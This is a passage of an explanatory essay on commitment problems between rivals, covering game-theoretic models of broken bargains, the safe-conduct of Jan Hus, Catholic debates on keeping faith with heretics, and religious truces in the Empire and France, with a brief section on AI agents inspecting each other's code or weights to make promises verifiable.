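# Verifiable promises between rivals: broken treaties and truces, and whether AI systems that inspect each other could do better

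## Why do promises fail when nobody can check them?

Two communities with incompatible values can both prefer dividing their resources to fighting over them, yet still fight because at least one cannot make its promise to keep the bargain believable. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Commitment problems have undone both religious truces and arms treaties. Some writers now expect advanced AI systems to bargain over the long-term future on behalf of people with rival values, and hope that these systems could avoid the problem by inspecting each other.

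Suppose two religious communities share a valley. Each believes the other's way of life is a grave error, and each would use the land differently if it had the whole valley to itself. Both would lose lives and harvests in a fight, and neither can be sure of winning, so some division of the land should suit both better than fighting.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows, with few assumptions, that some peaceful split is better for both rivals than war. Suppose two parties have $100 to split, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each party, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, if A wins a war with probability p, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize, both sides prefer any split that gives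 A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided.

Rival values make the second assumption look doubtful. The valley's fields can be divided, but it may have only one shrine. Fearon replies that parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots, and he mentions Mafia families that apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems. If the rivals drew lots for the shrine, for example, the winner would have only the loser's promise to hand it over.

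One reason the communities might fight anyway is that they don't know each other's strength. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both $80. Talking does not easily fix this, because a side that wants a bigger share has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Fearon writes that before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders could not simply announce how good their forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe them and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

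A commitment problem can persist even when both sides have all the relevant information. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, but would rather both lived than face a gunfight. Both men know this, but with no sheriff in town, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Expecting to meet again tomorrow doesn't help, because a man who trusts wrongly will be dead and unable to retaliate.

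The same thing can happen to the $100. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins three times in four. A surprise attack is now worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side, so peace would have to give each of them at least $55, which is more than the $100 can cover. An even split would still be better for both than open war, but neither can count on the other to respect it. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone explains many real wars. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme ideas about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such an advantage shrinks the range of workable bargains and makes other problems worse.

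In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) treats the power to bind oneself as an asset. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and it is useful because a company that nobody can sue will struggle to borrow money. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, but the kidnapper has no way to hold him to it. One of Schelling's desperate remedies is for the prisoner to commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence.

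### Four ways in which a promise fails

A party may openly deny that its promise binds it, claiming that the promise was void from the start or that it need not keep promises to people of that sort, and act accordingly. If the party can be sued, a court can enforce the promise anyway, just as it can hold a borrower to a debt whatever the borrower now thinks of it. Two communities with no common court need another remedy.

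A party may also break its promise in secret. Schelling gives the example of a man who sells his vote in an election with a secret ballot. The buyer can't see how the man votes, so he might offer to pay only if his candidate wins, which he can observe. But the result depends on thousands of other voters and is almost no evidence of how this man voted.

If a vote buyer pays only when the candidate wins, a seller who voted as promised goes unpaid when the candidate loses, because he cannot show anyone his ballot. A bargain can therefore fail even if nobody cheats, because one side cannot prove it complied. Sometimes proof exists but is dangerous to give. An inspection that shows a fortress has no forbidden weapons may also show an enemy where to attack it.

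Finally, a party may be sincere now and change later. Its leaders may die or its beliefs may shift. Fearon's analysis of preventive war shows that a change in strength is enough to undermine a promise, even if nobody's wishes change. Suppose A and B divide the valley's harvest every year, and A proposes the terms. A would win a war with probability 0.3 this year and 0.7 from next year on. Both sides value each harvest at nine-tenths of the one before, so holding the whole valley forever is worth ten of this year's harvests. The fighting itself would cause each side losses worth two harvests, whoever won.

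For B, war this year is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 harvests. A permanent split of 60% to B and 40% to A would be worth 6 harvests to B and 4 to A, and both would prefer it to war. But from next year A can demand 90% of every harvest and B will put up with it, because war will by then be worth no more to B than the remaining 10%. Even if A gives up the entire first harvest as a sweetener, B can look forward to only 1.9 harvests in all. So B attacks at once. In Fearon's notation, B attacks whenever

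δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where δ is the rate at which the parties discount the future (0.9 here), p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c_B is B's cost of war. With these figures the left side is 0.33 and the right side 0.02.

A may be sincere when it promises to stay content with 40%, but both sides know that A will be able to demand more next year. Fearon sees a similar difficulty in 1939, when Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

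### How fear alone can destroy a bargain

All of this can happen even when both parties are honest. Suppose the two communities have agreed on how to divide the valley, and each must now decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the agreement or break it by seizing the other's granaries. One community's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the same with the roles exchanged.

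| | The other keeps | The other breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 3 | −5 |
| **Break** | 2 | 0 |

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* calls a player trustworthy if its best reply to a partner who cooperates is to cooperate. Both communities are trustworthy in this sense. If A were sure that B would keep its promise, A would keep its own and get a payoff of 3 rather than 2.

But A is not sure that B will keep its promise. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that it will. Keeping is then worth 3q − 5(1 − q), or 8q − 5, to A, and breaking is worth 2q. Keeping is better only if 8q − 5 > 2q, which means q must be above 5/6, or about 83%. If each community thinks the other is 80% likely to keep its promise, keeping is worth 1.4 and breaking 1.6, so both break. Each gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had kept their promises, and each will probably conclude that it was right to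 be suspicious.

Cooperation requires a lot of trust here because a betrayed party loses 5. If it lost only 1, 50% trust would be enough. When betrayal means ruin, even fairly high trust is not enough.

Game theorists call a game like this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. Fearon doubts that it explains war well, because he argues that two states could solve a pure coordination problem by talking. One counterargument, which Charness (1998) credits in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* to the game theorist Robert Aumann, is that assurances carry no information. A community that means to break still does better if the other keeps, since it then gets 2 instead of 0, so it will give exactly the same assurances as a community that means to keep. The logic is hard to fault, but it is less clear whether people actually ignore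 such assurances. Charness says the effectiveness of talk before play has long been controversial.

Schelling illustrated the fear of being attacked first with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each may suspect the other of thinking the same about him. Schelling built a model to test whether such fears must feed on each other until somebody fires. In the model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, falling victim to one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking for no good reason.

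In this model, the two sides' fears do not build on each other. When each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both still choose to hold back. Once the chance for either side passes 50%, both attack, because the steadier side strikes first to protect itself and the other foresees this and strikes too. Below that threshold, two calculating parties who can see the real risks have nothing further to fear. Fears do build up if people shoot out of nervousness or rely on a fallible alarm. A side that grows more afraid sets its alarm to go off more easily, which makes a mistaken attack more likely and gives the other side more to fear.

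Whether a promise holds depends a good deal on what each party can see of the other, and actions can show more than words. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that states can reassure each other with costly signals, meaning acts that involve a real sacrifice or risk. One of the communities might, for example, pull down part of its own wall. On Kydd's account, this can work if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Schelling suggests dividing a large promise into small pieces, so that neither party has more than one piece at stake at a time. He also notes that a party can gain by visibly giving up its ability to surprise the other. For example, two partners who distrust each other put two padlocks on their vault so that neither can open it alone, and if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

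### When full trust does not help

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in this field, each side has a real temptation to break its promise. The name comes from a story in which the police question two prisoners separately, and each can go free by accusing the other. For the same two communities, the payoffs might be these.

| | The other keeps | The other breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 2 | −1 |
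| **Break** | 3 | 0 |

Breaking the promise now gets a community exactly 1 more than keeping it, whatever the other community does. Even if A is certain that B will keep its promise, A still breaks its own, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. B reasons the same way, so both break their promises and get 0, when they could each have had 2.

Good evidence about the other side would have saved the bargain in the stag hunt. Here, evidence that the other side will keep the bargain no matter what makes matters worse, because it makes betrayal safe. Both communities would need a conditional commitment, a binding rule of the form "I keep the bargain if I can establish that you will". If each has such a rule and can see that the other has it, neither can get the payoff of 3. If one community dropped the rule in order to break the bargain, the other would break it too, and the first would get 0 instead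 of 2. Expected future dealings can also discourage cheating to some extent, since a cheat loses later bargains, though the gunslingers example shows the limits of this.

In practice the communities may not know which of the two games they are in. A neighbour with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs has good reason to pretend to have stag hunt payoffs, which is one way a reasonable observer could end up at 80%.

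### The proposal for AI systems

People cannot look into each other's heads to see whether a promise is sincere. Under a proposal called mutual inspection, AI systems could do something close to that. Before or during an agreement, each system would examine the other's code, weights or reasoning, and keep the bargain only if the other was going to keep it too.

The systems are AI agents, which answer questions and also choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent acts for a principal, who may be a person, a state or a community like the ones in the valley. An agent's code is the text of the instructions that the computer carries out, and a programmer can read it line by line. Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code before they act. They call a set of such programs a program equilibrium if no party gains by submitting a different one.

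Much of what a modern AI system does, however, depends on its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, in its neural network. Programmers don't write these numbers; training adjusts them little by little until the network performs well. Two agents can run the same code with different weights, and one may keep a bargain that the other would break.

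## Did Catholics teach that promises to heretics need not be kept?

In the wars of religion that followed the Reformation, many Protestants believed that the Catholic Church allowed its members to break any promise to a heretic. Catholics defined a heretic as a baptised Christian who stubbornly rejected a doctrine of the Church, and they counted convinced Lutherans and Calvinists as heretics. If these Protestants were right, they could not rely on any treaty with a Catholic ruler, however solemnly the ruler swore to it.

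Catholics did not generally teach that promises to heretics could be broken, and several Catholic theologians wrote at length against the idea. But the belief had some basis, because Church law cancelled certain obligations to heretics, and in 1415 a Church council condemned a man who had come with a king's written promise of protection.

### The safe-conduct of Jan Hus

Jan Hus was a preacher in Prague who attacked the greed of the clergy and defended the English theologian John Wyclif, whose writings the Church had condemned. In 1414 Sigismund, the German king and later emperor, summoned him to answer for his views before a general council at Constance, a free city of the Empire. Hus wanted a safe-conduct, a ruler's written promise that nobody would harm him on the journey. According to Scott's *To Go, Stay, Tarry, and Return*, the two men spent months negotiating its terms.

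Hus set out on 11 October with only a letter assuring him that Sigismund had agreed to a safe-conduct. The safe-conduct reached him after he arrived in Constance. In it, Sigismund instructed his subjects, from princes of the Church down to toll collectors, to allow Hus and his companions "freely to go, stop, tarry, and return". It made no exception for heresy, although everyone involved knew heresy was the charge.

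John XXIII, one of three rival popes at the time, also promised two of the Bohemian nobles travelling with Hus that no one would hurt Hus, even if he had killed the pope's own brother, according to CCEL's *Huss at Constance*, a Protestant account. Before the end of the month, the bishop of Constance had Hus arrested. Sigismund was angry at first, but on 1 January 1415 he declared that he would not stop the council from dealing lawfully with people accused of heresy. By June he was telling the council that he would light the fire himself if a single heretic remained.

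Hus refused to recant. On 6 July the council handed him over "to the judgment of the secular authority", in the translation in the University of Oregon's *Decrees of the Council of Constance*. Church courts could not shed blood, so they left executions to lay rulers, in this case Sigismund. His officers burned Hus the same day.

CCEL concludes that the king broke his word to Hus. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Council of Constance* argues instead that the safe-conduct guaranteed Hus only against illegal violence, that it could not protect him from the sentence of his lawful judges, and that Hus knew this.

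Scott tests these readings by comparing the document with other medieval safe-conducts. In 1276 Peter III of Aragon gave two Muslims accused of murder a safe-conduct to come, stay and return while they testified in the case. In 1365 Peter IV of Aragon protected a prisoner from punishment for his past crimes, but only if he did not become a heretic. Rulers could evidently exclude heretics in writing, and Sigismund had not done so.

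Scott reads Sigismund's promise to mean that Hus could go home, though probably as a condemned man awaiting execution. She does not conclude that Hus had immunity. Hus himself had written to the king and queen of Bohemia that he would accept the penalty for heresy if the council convicted him. His imprisonment before any verdict and the council's refusal to let him return therefore look like clearer breaches than the death sentence.

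Sigismund seems to have learned to promise less. On 8 April 1415, with Hus still in prison, he cancelled all existing safe-conducts. In May he issued a new one to John XXIII, who had meanwhile fled the council and been caught. It covered John's safety in the city but did not include any right to return.

### What the council decreed

In September 1415, the council answered complaints about Hus's treatment with a declaration on safe-conducts, which Pope Martin V confirmed in 1418. The calendar of papal letters on British History Online summarises the declaration as a ruling that safe-conducts from secular princes to heretics or suspected heretics "are not to be observed".

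The Latin wording is narrower. Under it, a prince's safe-conduct cannot harm the Catholic faith or obstruct a Church court. The court may try and punish the holder even if he came to the place of trial only because he trusted the safe-conduct. A prince who has done what he can to keep his promise has no further obligation.

This rule is about jurisdiction. The council held that a king could not sign away the powers of a court that was not his, much as a mayor today cannot promise a visitor immunity from national prosecutors. The legal argument is respectable, but it did not protect the man who made the journey because he believed the king. The clause about people who would otherwise have stayed away shows that the council had considered people in his position.

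A harsher text about Hus also circulated. According to it, Hus had forfeited every safe-conduct by attacking the faith, and no natural, divine or human law required anyone to keep a promise to him if doing so would harm Catholicism. This is much closer to what Protestants feared, but it applies only to Hus and only to promises that would harm the faith if kept.

The council probably never enacted this text. The nineteenth-century Catholic historian Karl Joseph von Hefele and others have treated it as a draft because it does not appear in the usual manuscripts of the council's acts. The calendar entry for Martin's confirmation fits their view, since it lists the condemnations of Wyclif, Hus and Hus's friend Jerome of Prague, but only one declaration on safe-conducts, the general one. The Catholic Encyclopedia is probably right to deny that the council declared that "no faith should be kept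 with a heretic". Still, even a valid safe-conduct did not bind the court, so this would have been little comfort to a heretic deciding whether to trust one.

One man's promise had failed to protect Hus in 1415, so his followers, the Hussites, asked for promises from several parties, backed by soldiers. When another council invited them to Basel in 1432, their deputies demanded carefully drafted safe-conducts from the council, Sigismund, and the cities of Basel and Eger, CCEL reports. Two German princes agreed to supply troops to guard them during their stay and on the journey both ways.

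Safe-conducts for heretics also continued. Scott points to agreements later in the century under which Catholics and Hussites expected to travel safely among each other, even though the Church had declared some of the Hussites heretics.

### Oaths, goods and debts in Church law

The Latin word *fides* means both religious faith and the keeping of promises. In *Trust Beyond Faith*, Decock (2016) traces how Catholic lawyers worked out whether a person who had lost the faith could still hold others to their promises. Much of the difficulty came from the penalties that medieval canon law, the law of the Church, attached to heresy and excommunication. Excommunication cut a person off from the sacraments and, to a large extent, from the company of other Christians.

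In the eleventh century Pope Gregory VII excommunicated the emperor Henry IV in a dispute over the appointment of Church officials. In a ruling known as *Nos sanctorum*, Gregory released Christians from oaths of loyalty to anyone who had been excommunicated, and forbade them to remain loyal. So a pope did order Christians to break certain promises, but these were oaths of political allegiance, and the order applied whether or not the excommunicated person was a heretic. Pius V used the same power in 1570 when he declared Elizabeth I's subjects free of their oaths to her.

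Under another rule, Pope Boniface VIII's *Cum secundum leges*, heretics lost their property automatically. Boniface reasoned that people guilty of lesser crimes, such as incestuous marriage, already lost theirs. But no prince could seize the goods until a Church judge had found the owner guilty, and many theologians concluded that the heretic remained the true owner until then. The rule matters for promises because a debt owed to a heretic is part of his property. If he has forfeited everything, the debtor may decide that he no longer has to pay.

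Canon lawyers disagreed about whether a contract with an excommunicated person bound both parties. In the thirteenth century, Cardinal Hostiensis held that it bound only the excommunicated party, since otherwise the punishment would have no force. Niccolò de' Tedeschi, a fifteenth-century canonist known as Panormitanus, thought it bound both, but that a debtor should not pay an excommunicated creditor while the excommunication lasted, because dealing with him would endanger the debtor's soul. The debtor should instead leave the money in a sacred place. Once the Church had lifted the excommunication, the creditor could demand what he was owed.

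Panormitanus was thus postponing payment, not cancelling it, but this made little difference to a merchant whose debtor had stopped paying. Excommunication could last for years, and a Protestant would have had to submit to the Church he had left to end it.

The Spanish bishop and judge Diego de Covarrubias rejected Panormitanus's view in the sixteenth century. He argued that the ban on dealing with excommunicated people did not cover contact as slight as handing over money. The debtor therefore had to pay even while the ban was in force. Decock says Covarrubias offered few substantial arguments, but his authority was enough to change the prevailing opinion. Covarrubias did not challenge the political rule. He thought a private debt differed from an oath of loyalty to a prince, which the Church could still dissolve.

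The Flemish Jesuit Leonardus Lessius, who advised merchants in Antwerp, extended the defence of private debts in 1605. He read penal laws strictly and found nothing in them or in the Bible that excused a debtor from paying a heretic.

Francisco Suárez, a leading Jesuit theologian, did not go as far. He argued in 1603 that contracts with excommunicated people were valid because the parties had consented and no law invalidated them. But he accepted that specific laws did invalidate contracts made by heretics, so Protestants had some basis for suspecting that Catholic law treated their agreements as inferior.

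### The Catholic argument for keeping faith

Johannes Molanus, a theologian at Louvain, published a short book in Cologne in 1585 arguing that Catholics must keep their promises to heretics. He cited Covarrubias and other canon lawyers but relied mostly on examples from the Bible. Martin Becanus, a Jesuit from the Low Countries who later became confessor to the emperor Ferdinand II, wrote the fullest treatment. Decock dates it to 1608, but Religion & Liberty Online's *Religious toleration in a religious state*, which introduces the first English translation, gives 1607.

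Becanus called it a blatant lie that Catholics taught that promises to heretics need not be kept. He also accused Protestants of spreading the lie for their own benefit, since anyone who believes the other side need not keep its word has an excuse for breaking his own.

His argument starts with what makes a promise binding at all, before heretics come into it.

1. Every promise binds through truth, which requires a person's words to match his thoughts and his actions.
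2. It also binds through fidelity. Someone who makes a promise that another accepts gives that other person a right to demand what he promised.
3. If each side undertakes to do something for the other, as in a sale, justice binds them too, because each must give the other his due.
4. If the parties swear to the agreement, religion binds them as well, and breaking it is perjury.
5. It is never permissible to lie. Perfidy, injustice and sacrilege are worse than a plain lie, so they are never permissible either.
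6. These duties are the same whether the other party is a Catholic or a heretic.

It follows that a Catholic must keep a valid promise to a heretic as fully as a promise to another Catholic. The argument depends mainly on the sixth step, which Becanus supports by claiming that some acts are wrong in themselves. If breaking a promise is wrong in itself, then no pretext, including the other person's religion, can make it right.

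Becanus held that Catholics had to keep their promises to heretics, even though heretics had broken faith with God. He argued that this offence was for God to judge and had no bearing on contracts between people. Catholics agreed that they had to keep their word to pagans and Turks, so he saw no reason to treat heretics worse.

He also gave the biblical example of Joshua, whom God rewarded for observing a treaty with the Gibeonites, who were not Israelites. God later punished Saul for breaking it. In 1444 Vladislaus, king of Poland and Hungary, broke a treaty with the Ottoman sultan Murad II and lost disastrously to him at Varna. Becanus took the defeat as God's punishment for the broken promise. Other writers used the same episode as evidence that Catholics taught that such promises need not be kept, because a papal legate had urged Vladislaus to attack. Voltaire still used it this way in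 the eighteenth century, claiming that Catholics had a duty not to keep faith with heretics.

Becanus then had to deal with the older laws. He noted that Martin V had narrowed the duty to avoid excommunicated people, so that it covered only those excommunicated by name and notorious attackers of clergy. He said he knew of nobody in the Empire who had been excommunicated by name for heresy. Confiscation was a separate punishment that took effect only after a judge had passed sentence and officers had carried it out. That rarely happened in Germany, though it was a real threat in Spain and Italy.

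I find little to fault in this as an argument about private contracts, but a nervous Protestant could have found at least two gaps. First, a heretic kept his rights only until a court confiscated them, and Catholics ran the court. Second, Becanus defended only promises that were valid, and a promise to do something against divine law was not. A Catholic who thought it sinful to tolerate heresy could therefore claim that a religious truce was void from the start, and some Catholics did claim this about the Peace of Augsburg of 1555.

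Becanus did not take that route. He thought a ruler could tolerate heretics to prevent something worse, such as a religious war, and Religion & Liberty Online notes that his principle also covered agreements of this kind. He later recommended that Ferdinand tolerate the Protestant nobles of Lower Austria. But he did not favor religious liberty, and although he was willing to keep promises to heretics, he advised Catholics to avoid making contracts with them in the first place. He considered heresy a contagious disease and thought Catholics who did business with heretics might lose their own faith. If those Catholics were rich or powerful, simple people might take their dealings as approval of the heresy. He also warned that heretics were people of bad character.

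### Why denials did not settle the matter

A careful reader of the Catholic authorities in 1610 could have concluded that most of them now upheld private contracts with heretics, that the pope still claimed the power to dissolve oaths to an excommunicated ruler, and that a Church court could override a prince's safe-conduct. But people commonly held the much simpler belief that Catholics did not have to keep promises to heretics.

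In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that a government should not tolerate people who teach that promises to heretics need not be kept. No sect would openly say that its members could break their promises, he wrote, but this teaching came to the same thing. Those who held it could call anyone outside their church a heretic whenever they liked, and so reserved for themselves the privilege of breaking promises. He made a similar complaint about the claim that excommunicated kings lose their crowns.

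Locke did not name Catholics in that passage, and he saw no harm in their belief about the bread and wine of the Mass. He objected to a doctrine about promises. Catholics who rejected that doctrine should therefore have been exempt from his objection, but they first had to convince people that they rejected it.

Parliament's relief act of 1778 lifted some of the penalties on English Catholics who took a new oath of allegiance. The oath required them to reject as "unchristian and impious" the principle "that no faith is to be kept with heretics". They also swore that they meant the words in their ordinary sense, with no mental reservation and no dispensation from the pope. Ireland had adopted a similar oath in 1774.

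A decade later English Catholics were seeking further relief, and the prime minister, William Pitt, wanted authoritative statements of what their Church taught. A committee of English Catholics asked the universities of Paris, Louvain, Douai, Salamanca, Alcalá and Valladolid whether the pope had any civil authority in England, whether he could release the king's subjects from their oath of allegiance, and whether any Catholic principle justified breaking faith with heretics. In 1788 and 1789 all six universities answered no to all three questions, and the Louvain theologians were astonished that anyone still needed to ask.

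Such answers are hard to trust, because a person who thinks he may deceive heretics can also lie to them about thinking so. Suppose a Protestant believes there is a 30% chance that his Catholic neighbour holds the doctrine, and the neighbour swears that he does not. If an honest neighbour and a deceitful one would both take the oath, it is no evidence, and the chance is still 30%. If one deceitful neighbour in ten would refuse, the oath lowers the chance only to about 28%.

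The oath could even have made Catholics who swore it look less trustworthy, because some honest Catholics refused oaths of this sort over other clauses, usually about the pope's powers. If two in ten honest Catholics refused, but only one in ten deceitful Catholics did, the chance that a neighbour who swore was deceitful would rise slightly, to about 33%. More elaborate wording does not solve this, because a deceiver can also use a mental reservation when swearing to a clause that rules them out.

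Aumann's objection to assurances before a stag hunt applies here. If the payoffs were the same as the valley communities' in that game, a Protestant who put the chance of Catholic bad faith at 30% would break the agreement first, and Catholics would then have new evidence that it was Protestants who could not be trusted.

The universities' replies were somewhat better evidence than a neighbour's oath. A doctrine can guide ordinary believers only if it reaches them, and it is hard to teach people in secret that they may break their promises while every well-known faculty publicly teaches the opposite. A Catholic who later cheated a Protestant could not have cited Paris or Salamanca in his defence. But the replies were only about teaching, so they could not show what a particular ruler would do when he could gain by breaking his word.

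The most convincing evidence against the charge was that most Catholic lords gave up their seats in Parliament rather than make a declaration against Catholic beliefs, which was required of every member from 1678 until 1829. If Catholics had felt free to swear falsely to heretics, these lords could have made the declaration, kept their seats and gone on hearing Mass in private. A deceiver would have had little reason to give up his seat, so their refusal was stronger evidence than a signed denial. However, it was evidence only about those who refused, and a suspicious Protestant could still wonder about the men who had sworn.

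## How did fear of betrayal break religious truces?

Catholic and Protestant rulers had to make peace without trusting each other. They signed religious truces, which were agreements to live under common terms while each side still believed the other was in error. In the Holy Roman Empire, a union of mostly German territories under an elected emperor, the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 preserved a general peace for about sixty years. In France, one royal peace after another collapsed. Musée protestant's *Les huit guerres de religion* (2016) counts eight religious wars there between 1562 and 1598.

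Fear of betrayal explains much of what happened in France but less of what happened in the Empire, where both sides openly exploited unclear terms whenever they were strong enough.

### The Peace of Augsburg

Ferdinand, the brother and deputy of the emperor Charles V, negotiated the peace with the Imperial Diet. This was an assembly of the princes, prelates and cities that made up the Empire's "estates", and some of them had fought two wars against each other in the previous ten years. They saw that agreement on doctrine would take too long and put it off, as the extracts in RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555* show. The preamble, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, complains of the estates' continual "bitterness and distrust toward each other". The main terms were these:

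- Catholic and Lutheran estates would not make war on each other over religion.
- Each prince could choose either faith for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could sell their goods and leave.
- No ruler would try to convert another ruler's subjects or take them under his protection.
- Lutherans could keep most of the Church property they had taken before the Treaty of Passau in 1552.
- Calvinists and all other groups had no protection.

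The estates could not agree about bishops. Many German bishops also governed territories, and a bishop with the same rights as other princes could have become a Lutheran and made his territory Lutheran too. Ferdinand decreed that any prelate who left the Catholic Church had to give up his office and its income at once, and that a Catholic would succeed him. Historians call this clause the ecclesiastical reservation. The text includes an acknowledgment that the two sides had not agreed on it.

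The clause could affect which side controlled the election of the emperor. In 1583 the archbishop of Cologne, one of the seven electors, became a Protestant and tried to keep his post. If he had succeeded, Protestants would have held four of the seven votes, but Catholic troops drove him out.

### Ferdinand's secret declaration

Lutherans worried about fellow believers who lived under bishops. On 24 September 1555, the day before the peace, Ferdinand signed and sealed a separate declaration about them. The *Declaratio Ferdinandea* (Europäische Religionsfrieden Digital, 2013) records that the Lutheran estates had warned him that bishops who forced such subjects to convert would provoke war between lords and subjects. The Catholic estates objected, and Ferdinand again settled the matter himself. Knights, towns and communes that had long practised Lutheranism under church princes could continue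 until the two faiths reached a final settlement.

The peace contained a clause that made any declaration against it void. Ferdinand therefore wrote in his declaration that the clerical estates had agreed, as a favour to him, to waive that clause in this one case. The waiver was recorded only in the declaration itself, so anyone who doubted the declaration had no separate record to check.

Ferdinand left the declaration out of the published peace, and nobody sent it to the Imperial Chamber Court, which heard disputes under the peace. For almost twenty years this hardly mattered, because most church princes left their Lutheran subjects alone. But in 1571 a new abbot of Fulda began restoring Catholicism in his small territory, and from 1574 the archbishop of Mainz did the same in the Eichsfeld, a district he ruled in central Germany. Protestant princes then cited the declaration. Many Catholics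 replied that they had never heard of it, and some questioned whether it was genuine.

In 1575 the Protestant electors tried to add the declaration to the promises that Ferdinand's grandson Rudolf had to make before they elected him king. The clerical electors refused, and the Diet of 1576 also ended without confirming it.

Historians generally accept the document as authentic, but the Lutherans could not prove that it bound anyone. Ferdinand had died in 1564, and because he had kept the concession quiet to avoid offending Catholics, there was no public record of it when Lutherans needed one. Secrecy probably helped him get the peace signed, but it later harmed the people he meant to protect.

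### How lawyers narrowed the peace

In 1586 Erstenberger, a secretary at the emperor's court, published a fuller Catholic attack, *De Avtonomia*, under a dead man's name. He gave a chapter to the declaration's formal defects and concluded that it had no force against the peace and that nobody should confirm it. He also regarded the peace as an emergency measure that Catholics had to tolerate only while the emergency lasted.

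This view had some basis in how Catholics had defended the peace. Jesse, in *Die Entwicklung zum Religionsfrieden von Augsburg 1555*, notes that Charles V appealed to necessity in his instructions for the Diet, and that theologians and lawyers had long argued that one may permit a lesser evil to avoid a greater one. But if only necessity excuses a truce, a party that grows stronger can claim that the excuse no longer applies.

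Under one article of the peace, it was to last until the estates restored religious unity, and a general council of the Church was named as one way to do so. Some Catholics therefore argued that the Council of Trent, which closed in 1563, had settled the question and ended the truce. The argument was weak because the Lutherans had not accepted Trent and because, under the same article, the peace would remain in force if councils and talks failed. The article also called the peace "durable, permanent, unlimited, and eternal".

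Paul Laymann, a Jesuit at Dillingen, made a subtler argument in 1629. He accepted that the peace bound Catholics, but he treated it as a set of exceptions to Church law. On this view, Protestants had only the rights the text of the peace expressly gave them.

Suppose a Lutheran duke had closed a monastery in his duchy in 1560. He could cite the article of the Peace of Augsburg that protected religious arrangements Lutherans had made, or might later make, in their own lands. A Catholic lawyer could answer that the monastery belonged to God and the Church, and that the peace protected only property taken before 1552. Neither reading is absurd. Kohnle's *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555* describes the peace as a compromise with many omissions and ambiguities. Protestants stretched it too. According to *The Juridification of Natural Law* (2010), Luther had claimed that nobody should coerce belief,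 and the jurist Christoph Besold turned this into a legal right that subjects could assert against their rulers.

On 6 March 1629, without consulting the Diet, Emperor Ferdinand II issued the Edict of Restitution, which made the Catholic reading of the Peace of Augsburg law. *The Catholic Triumph*, from German History in Documents and Images, estimates that full enforcement would have returned more than a dozen prince-bishoprics and some 500 monasteries and other foundations to the Catholics. Ferdinand sent commissioners to demand the property, threatened anyone who refused with outlawry, and told the Imperial Chamber Court to follow his interpretation in future cases.

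Ferdinand II argued that all the estates had sworn to keep every clause of the peace, including the reservation that Protestants said they had never accepted. He also used the old declaration, which was supposed to protect Lutherans ruled by bishops, as evidence that they had no protection. He reasoned that the Lutherans would hardly have needed to ask for a special declaration if the peace had given subjects religious freedom.

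### From Bayonne to Meaux

The French wars show more clearly how fear itself could cause an attack. In June 1565 Catherine de' Medici, mother of the young King Charles IX, travelled to Bayonne to see her daughter, the queen of Spain. There the Duke of Alba, acting for the Spanish king, urged her to act against the Huguenots (French Calvinists). She seems to have made no firm commitment, but the Huguenots could not know this, and many came to believe that she and Alba had agreed to destroy them.

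Two years later Alba marched an army from Italy to the Netherlands, passing close to France's eastern border. The Crown hired 6,000 Swiss soldiers as a precaution and kept them after he was gone. A cautious government might well have done this, but so might one preparing to arrest the Huguenot leaders.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Huguenots thought there was a 30% chance that the Crown was planning an attack. Suppose also that the Crown would certainly keep the soldiers if it was planning one, and would keep them half the time if it wasn't. If the Huguenots then saw the soldiers stay, they should raise their estimate to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%. Even 30% may have been too great a risk for people who expected to die if they were betrayed, as it would have been for the two communities in the valley.

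In September 1567 the Huguenot leaders, the Prince of Condé and Admiral Coligny, tried to seize King Charles IX near Meaux to remove him from the influence of the Guises, a powerful Catholic family. Charles escaped to Paris, guarded by the same Swiss soldiers, and the second war began.

The Huguenots called Meaux self-defence, but ambitious rebels would have said the same, so the king had little reason to believe them. Peace returned in March 1568 and lasted about six months. The Crown then banned Protestant worship. Musée protestant's *Point de vue synoptique des huit édits* (2014) points out that the Crown's ordinances of that September described the religious peace as provisional.

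### Saint-Germain and the massacre

The Peace of Saint-Germain ended the third war on 8 August 1570. It allowed Protestants to worship wherever they had been doing so a week earlier. It also gave them four surety towns, fortified towns they would hold as security for the king's promises. According to Musée protestant's *Third war of religion (1568-1570)*, they could hold La Rochelle, Cognac, La Charité-sur-Loire and Montauban for two years, with garrisons at the king's expense. The Pope and the Spanish ambassador condemned the peace, and many French Catholics resented the king's loss of control over the four towns.

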